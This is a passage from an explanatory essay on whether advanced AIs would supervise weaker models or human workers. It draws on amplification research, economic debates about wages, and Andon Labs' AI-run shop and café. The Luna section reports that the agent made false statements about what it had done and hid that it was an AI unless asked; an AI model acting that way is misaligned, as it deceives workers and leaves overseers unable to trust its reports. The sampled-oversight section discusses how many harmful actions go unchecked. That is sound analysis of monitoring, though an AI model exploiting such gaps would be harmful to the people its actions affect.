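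Copies can also help by each attempting the whole task instead of dividing it. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempt real software problems. A single attempt solved 67 per cent of them. With eight attempts per problem, at least one was right for 79 per cent of the problems, and a selection process that couldn't see the final tests chose a correct attempt for 76.4 per cent.

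Their analysis also supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. If each attempt has a chance *a* of producing a useful step, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does so is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ. This approaches 100 per cent as *k* grows, unless *a* is zero, when it stays at zero. Splitting the step into easier ones may help in that case, but somebody has to work out how to split it.

The most impressive result from a large team of agents came from strong ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI system proved in September 2026 that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they used about a century of agent time. The result shows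 that many agents can contribute to one very hard proof, but Yudkowsky's doubt was about agents that couldn't understand the mathematics.

### Checking a sample

Oversight takes extra computing because every judgment uses many model calls. In the 2018 experiments, producing one answer took 3 to 10 calls to the learner and as many to the model that imitated the person. The learner reused each answer about ten times, so total computing only doubled. Judging open-ended work could take much more computing, especially if single judgments are unreliable.

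Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that if a judge prefers the better of two answers with probability ½ + *σ*, the majority of *v* independent votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2*vσ*²). By this bound, a judge who is right 54 per cent of the time needs about 940 votes to guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent, and one who is right 59 per cent of the time needs about 185. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so real votes would reduce the error less.

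Suppose a judgment takes 50 times as many resources as an ordinary action by the learner. Checking every action then adds 5,000 per cent to the resources needed, while checking 1 per cent of actions adds only 50 per cent. Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown is "almost totally doomed", since a careful project has to keep up with less careful ones.

A small sample of the overseer's judgments can be enough to train the learner, because the learner generalises from them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and Brown trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on about 0.1 per cent of their interactions. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* suggests training a low-compute evaluator to predict the overseer's judgments, and using the overseer only for the cases that would teach the learner most. However, the overseer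 has to keep judging new samples, because the learner produces new kinds of answers as it changes.

An overseer that checks only a sample of actions gives up the chance to stop a harmful one before it happens. The table assumes that the learner takes a million actions, 100 of them seriously harmful, and that the overseer chooses at random which ones to check.

| Share of actions checked | Added cost | Harmful actions that nobody checks, on average |
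|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000% | 0 |
| 10% | 500% | 90 |
| 1% | 50% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99.9 |

An overseer that checks 1 per cent of the learner's actions sees, on average, one in every 100 harmful ones and can train the learner not to repeat it. Missing the other 99 is acceptable if they only wasted some time, but not if one of them destroyed a hospital's records. If a check costs as much as 50 ordinary actions and one action in 10,000 is harmful, checking everything is worthwhile once the average harm exceeds the cost of 500,000 ordinary actions, assuming that checks always catch harmful actions.

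An overseer that knows which actions are dangerous can check only those. If they make up 2 per cent of the total, checking them doubles the cost. Christiano also proposes searching in advance for situations in which the learner is likely to behave badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) similarly describes a version of amplification in which the overseer examines the model itself from time to time during training. These examinations don't have to be repeated for every action the model later takes, but they have to find the fault before it causes harm.

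### Would the overseer choose to do this?

Christiano and colleagues point out that ten copies of a model that together did only 10 per cent better than one would be good enough for amplification, because the copies only have to help "at all". An employer would never hire ten people on those terms, but the next model learns to do as well alone, and everybody who runs it benefits. Suppose the overseer makes 100,000 judgments, each costing as much as 50 ordinary answers, and the trained model then gives a billion answers. Oversight adds half a per cent to the cost of each answer. It is an investment, like training an apprentice, except that developers can copy the model and it can't leave for another firm.

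The designers decide whether to use computing for supervision, and they give up whatever else they could have done with it. The copies in the overseer don't weigh supervision against other work. The fact that an overseer supervises a weaker learner is therefore no evidence that it would choose to.

Suppose the overseer could choose whether to train the learner, and cared only about getting its own questions answered. Answering a question itself takes 50 units of work, while the learner's answer takes 1. If judging an answer takes as much work as producing one, checking everything brings the total to 51 units per question, so the overseer would do better alone. Checking 1 per cent of answers brings the average down to 1.5 units, a saving of 48.5. If the learner is right 95 per cent of the time, delegating is worthwhile as long as the harm from an unnoticed error is equivalent to less than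 about 980 units. If that harm is 500 units, the overseer would recover the 5 million units used for training after about 210,000 questions. It would therefore choose to train the learner if it had many routine questions, but not if it had a few dangerous ones.

This result depends on the learner being much cheaper to run than the overseer. The lawyer's problem was that she became faster than her assistant, whereas an amplified overseer is better than its learner but slower. If the overseer were also faster and cheaper, it would save no time or money by asking the learner. It could still value the learner's improvement for its own sake, as some professors value their students' progress, or expect the learner to become useful later. But iterated amplification replaces the helpers with a better model after every round, so even an overseer that willingly trained weak agents would have little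 reason to keep them.

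## A superintelligence and human workers

Economists who expect people to keep working alongside a superintelligence argue that limited computing power would prevent it from doing everything at once, so people would keep the tasks in which they had a comparative advantage, even if the superintelligence were better at every task. Critics mostly accept this principle but doubt that people would be worth the trouble of employing, or that the pay would be enough to live on.

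### The case for employment

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines an AI that is better than people at every task. Running it takes computing power, which is limited at any given time, while human work takes none. Suppose an hour-long medical appointment is worth $1,000 if the AI is the doctor and $200 if a person is. The same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering. The AI is worth five times as much as a person as a doctor, but using it as one would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so a person should see the patient.

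Many of Smith's readers replied that computing power will become too cheap to matter. He answers that the relevant cost of using AI for routine work is the value of the best alternative use, not the physical cost of computing. That value rises as society gets richer and wants more from its AI. People would also have more to spend. If average income reached $10 million a year, he suggests, customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

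AI is scarce for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, while several billion people have jobs. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

Restrepo (2025) formalizes the argument in *We Won't be Missed*. Suppose replicating a piece of human work takes *α* units of computing power, and each unit would otherwise produce *A* units of output. A person who does the work then adds *A* × *α* to the economy, and competition between employers brings their pay to that amount. If replicating an hour of a plumber's work would use computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere, the plumber earns $40 an hour.

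If computing power and labour are the only scarce resources, people's combined wages can't fall below what they were before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much there as they used to. But wages eventually stop rising while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

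### Smith's conditions

Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, but doesn't claim that they certainly will. When he reposted it in 2026, he complained that many people had read only the first half. The argument needs a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or a legal restriction on the land and energy that data centres can use.

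A general shortage of energy is not specific to AI, because people need energy too. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks this may never happen, because chip factories are hard to build. The cost of a new factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much over time, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips. If energy became the limit, he would expect governments to step in.

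He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. Even then, a few owners might become enormously rich while everyone else got a small pay rise, and work might shift between people and AI too quickly for people to adapt. For example, if AI took over medicine for ten years and then moved to more valuable work, medical schools would have declined in the meantime.

### When explaining takes longer than the work

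Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that explaining a job to a person may take longer than the AI would need to do it. Finding the right person and agreeing on a price also take time. One of his readers replied that AIs would have such valuable work to do that hiring one for an ordinary job would be far too expensive. This doesn't answer the objection if an AI has to do the explaining, because a higher value on the AI's time raises the cost of explaining the job and the cost of doing it by the same proportion, as with the lawyer who became ten times faster.

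A better reply is that people can have jobs without an AI supervising them. The doctor in Smith's example can treat a patient without an AI giving instructions or checking the result. People could go on employing one another if AI were too expensive for them to use. An AI could also order finished goods from people without supervising their work. So Smith could be right about jobs even if a superintelligence never found it worthwhile to supervise anyone.

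Newman also points out that jobs use up valuable inputs, and that an AI would get more out of them. Suppose a donor kidney is worth $1 million to the patient, and an AI surgeon succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a human surgeon 94 per cent. Using the human surgeon loses $50,000 on average. Even if the human worked for nothing, using them would make sense only if the operation would take more than $50,000 worth of the AI's time.

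Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares people in an economy full of advanced AIs to a moody seven-year-old in today's economy. An office or a high-tech factory wouldn't hire the child, and would probably pay to keep him out because he would disrupt the work. If he could legally start a company, it would never grow beyond a lemonade stand. The child still has a comparative advantage in something, but in an office he would be like Kremer's careless worker, who lowers output even when he works for free.

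The comparison is most convincing for workplaces where mistakes are expensive. It is weaker elsewhere, because a seven-year-old needs supervision in almost any job, while most adults can follow instructions for a whole day and ask for help when they need it. An AI that hired adults for these other jobs would have much less supervising to do than an office that hired a child.

### Wages too low to live on

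Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that people might keep their comparative advantage and still starve if they had only their wages. Almost anyone can find work by accepting low enough pay. The delegation condition has the same implication. Rearranging it shows that the most a supervisor would pay for a task is

*w* × (*p* × *t* − *e* − *r*),

and nothing in this formula depends on the price of food.

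Barnett uses a standard model in which output depends on productivity, labour, capital and land. With illustrative numbers for the exponents, output is proportional to

*productivity* × *labour*⁰·⁶ × *capital*⁰·³ × *land*⁰·¹.

The wage equals the extra output from one more worker. Building AIs that can do any job is like adding workers. If these AIs increased the supply of labour a thousandfold and nothing else changed, the wage would fall to about 6 per cent of its old level. If capital also increased a thousandfold, the wage would fall by only half. It would still fall because the supply of land is fixed, and productivity would have to double to restore the old wage.

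AI would probably raise productivity too, and Barnett thinks wages may keep rising for many years after AI can do every job. But he doesn't expect this to last, because technology has physical limits. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

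The fall could come sooner if AI becomes cheap quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If an AI that could replace a particular worker cost $100,000 a year to run, the same trend would cut the cost to about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. Under Restrepo's rule, the worker's pay for that job would fall with that cost. His model assumes that such improvements eventually stop. The cost of automating physical work may fall much more slowly, since it needs robots as well as computing power.

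Byrnes describes the disagreement as a clash between two economic principles. One predicts that the price of chips, electricity and robots will stay high, and the other predicts that it will stay low. Smith's argument depends on the price staying high, because expensive AI leaves well-paid work for people. If the price falls far enough, anyone who competes with the machines has to work for as little as the machines cost.

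Barnett gives the main reply to his own argument in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. Restrepo adds that if land is scarce, wages and rents combined should still rise, even if wages alone fall. The people most at risk would therefore be those who own nothing and have no government willing to support them. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

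### Land and energy that machines could use

A person uses land and energy whether or not anyone employs them. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would spend these resources on people. Farmland could hold solar panels instead, and the materials for houses could go into robots. A shortage of chips might make people useful in the short run, but in the long run the ruler would do better to build more chip factories.

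Smith didn't dispute the logic. He compared it to a classroom example in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. He repeated that comparative advantage needs some limit on how much energy people can turn into computing power, and said he didn't know whether that limit would last. If it didn't, governments could cap the electricity that data centres use, or nationalise natural resources and share the proceeds, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does.

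By the end, they agreed that people would have plenty of work if either nature or the law limited the supply of AI. They also agreed that without such a limit, many people would become very poor unless they had a share of the wealth. Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit.

### Yudkowsky's four conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a more general version of this objection in reply to Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Yudkowsky thinks that people would trade with ant colonies only if

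1. people could communicate with them cheaply;
2. the colonies kept their bargains;
3. people could find useful tasks that the colonies would do reliably;
4. people couldn't make a better technology that did the same work with fewer resources.

The fourth condition rules out machines, as well as ants that people have bred to eat less and accept a smaller share of the gains. Yudkowsky considers it the most important condition, and the one that human workers would fail to meet. His example is the *Matrix* films, in which machines use people to generate electricity. The machines could talk to people and pay them to pedal generator bicycles, and some people would keep pedalling, but it wouldn't be worthwhile because there are much more efficient ways to generate power. Farmers replaced horses for much the same reason, and Yudkowsky thinks that some technology could do anything a person does with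 fewer resources.

He would be wrong only if there were some useful task for which a person used fewer resources than any machine, counting the machine's manufacture and repair. A person's energy needs look modest at first. Someone who gets 100 watts from food uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour working day. A robot working at the same speed would have to run on less than 300 watts to use less energy.

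The comparison changes once it includes the land that grows the food. Crops store at most about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, while solar panels convert about 20 per cent. The land that feeds one person could therefore generate at least 2,000 watts of electricity around the clock. A robot working eight hours a day could draw 6,000 watts and still need no more land than the person. This estimate leaves out the cost of making the robot and storing its energy, as well as the cost of the person's housing, clothes and medical care. In the long run, people would probably need some other advantage, such as being much cheaper to maintain.

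Yudkowsky's claim is less certain in the short run. Somebody has to design and build a better machine, and people can do the work until then. It may not be worth building a machine for a job that comes up only once.

The claim also depends on who owns the land. If a superintelligence controls everything, it has to count all the resources needed to keep a person alive, because it could have used them for something else. If people own land and shares and can feed themselves, it only has to pay them enough to make the job worth taking. Hiring a person for a task could then be cheaper than using a machine, even though the machine uses fewer resources in total.

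### A task that takes a second and a task that needs a body

The delegation condition can hold for one task and fail for another, even with the same AI and the same worker. Suppose an AI's time is worth $3,600 an hour, or $1 a second. It could summarise a report in one second, but it would need one second to ask a person to do it and another to check the summary. Even if the person worked for free and never made a mistake, the AI would spend $2 of its time to save $1.

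Raising the value of the AI's time wouldn't change this. Asking would make sense only if explaining and checking took less time than writing the summary, or if the person knew something the AI didn't, as in Ide and Talamàs's example.

The second task is to replace a valve at a remote pumping station. The AI knows how to do it but has no body there, so *p* × *t* becomes the chance of success multiplied by the cost of the AI's best alternative. The worker charges $150 for three hours and succeeds nine times in ten. The AI spends 60 seconds giving instructions, answering questions and looking at photographs of the finished job.

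| Task and best alternative | Supervision | Supervision and pay | Saving | Worth it? | Most the AI would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, which the AI can do itself for $1 | $2 | $2 or more | $1 at most | No | Nothing |
| Valve, with a robot that costs $2,000 to send | $60 | $210 | $1,800 | Yes | $1,740 |
| Valve, with a robot nearby that costs $120 | $60 | $210 | $108 | No | $48 |
| Valve, with a robot nearby that costs $60 | $60 | $210 | $54 | No | Nothing |

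If no robot is nearby, hiring the worker is a bargain, however much more intelligent the AI is. If a robot can do the job for $120, the worker could still compete by accepting $48, or $16 an hour. If the robot costs only $60, the AI would do better to use it even if the worker charged nothing.

The value of the AI's time matters more for the valve than for the summary. If each second were worth $100, a minute of supervision would cost $6,000. The AI should then send the $2,000 robot instead, as long as the robot needed little of its attention. Having a cheaper AI supervise the worker might be better still. A superintelligence that wanted human labour would therefore probably leave supervision to something much less capable than itself.

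### AI agents that have hired people

Ordinary AI models began hiring people for physical work in 2026. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and ran the shop using security cameras, email and a phone line.

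The shop needed painting before it opened. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, explained the job in one phone call, paid them when they had finished and posted a review. Luna had earlier tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan, probably after choosing the wrong country from a menu.

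Luna then hired two full-time workers to run the shop. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes, that Luna did most of the talking, and that about half of the applicants got offers. Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and it failed to schedule any staff for opening day. One of the new workers, Felix Johnson, told reporters that he was impressed but "a little jarred", according to Moneywise. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies the shop as an AI incident, partly because of the camera surveillance and Luna's false statements about what it had done.

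Luna was weakest at checking on workers. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the dismissal in August. A co-founder of Andon Labs said that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. Other workers called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

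Andon Labs ran a similar experiment with a café in Stockholm. The café's lead agent, Mona, advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026). Mona had more trouble with the kitchen. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the agent's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

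Neither agent was a superintelligence, and the staff knew more than Mona about cooking eggs. The experiments show that an AI can have an obvious reason to hire people, since somebody has to unlock the door and serve customers, but not that supervising them is profitable. By August the San Francisco shop had made sales but no profit, and people at Andon Labs were still spending time supervising Luna.

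### Reasons other than efficiency

An AI might also supervise people for reasons other than saving money, such as a legal requirement. If only a person could sign a prescription or approve a dismissal, an AI that needed either one done would need a person, however long the briefing took. Laws can also make hiring people less attractive. Andon Labs formally employs the workers at its San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so a poor decision by Luna can't simply cut off their income. An AI that had to offer such terms itself would have to weigh a larger pay bill against the value of the work.

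Customers may prefer human workers to machines. Restrepo suggests that live performance and hospitality could remain human work because the economy can grow without automating them. He is more doubtful about medicine and therapy, where enough computing power might make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better doctor for their sick child because it was a machine.

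Byrnes adds that people can't prosper just by selling services to one another if they buy everything else from machines. Suppose they spend 40 per cent of their income on one another's services and the rest on goods made by AI. Of every $100 they start with, $40 comes back as wages, then $16, then $6.40. They need a steady income from somewhere else, such as shares, rents or public payments. With such an income they could afford to employ one another, but they would also need jobs less.

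Finally, an AI might value human activity for its own sake, as some professors value their students' learning. The benefit *b* added to the delegation condition for professors can make up for a loss of any size. Parents accept such losses when a child helps in the kitchen. A parent who could bake a cake alone in 30 minutes may be glad to spend 50 baking it with a child, because the child enjoys baking or learns something.

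A superintelligence with similar values would probably have enough computing power to do the same. Suppose it spent a minute a day supervising each of eight billion people and got nothing useful in return. This would occupy about 5.6 million agents around the clock, or 3 to 17 per cent of the advanced agents that Epoch AI estimates could run on the chips shipped through 2027. The share would shrink as computing power grew. But many people want their work to be needed as well as permitted, and an AI that cared about this couldn't make their work needed by inventing jobs. It might do more good by leaving people to run their own projects and helping only when they asked.
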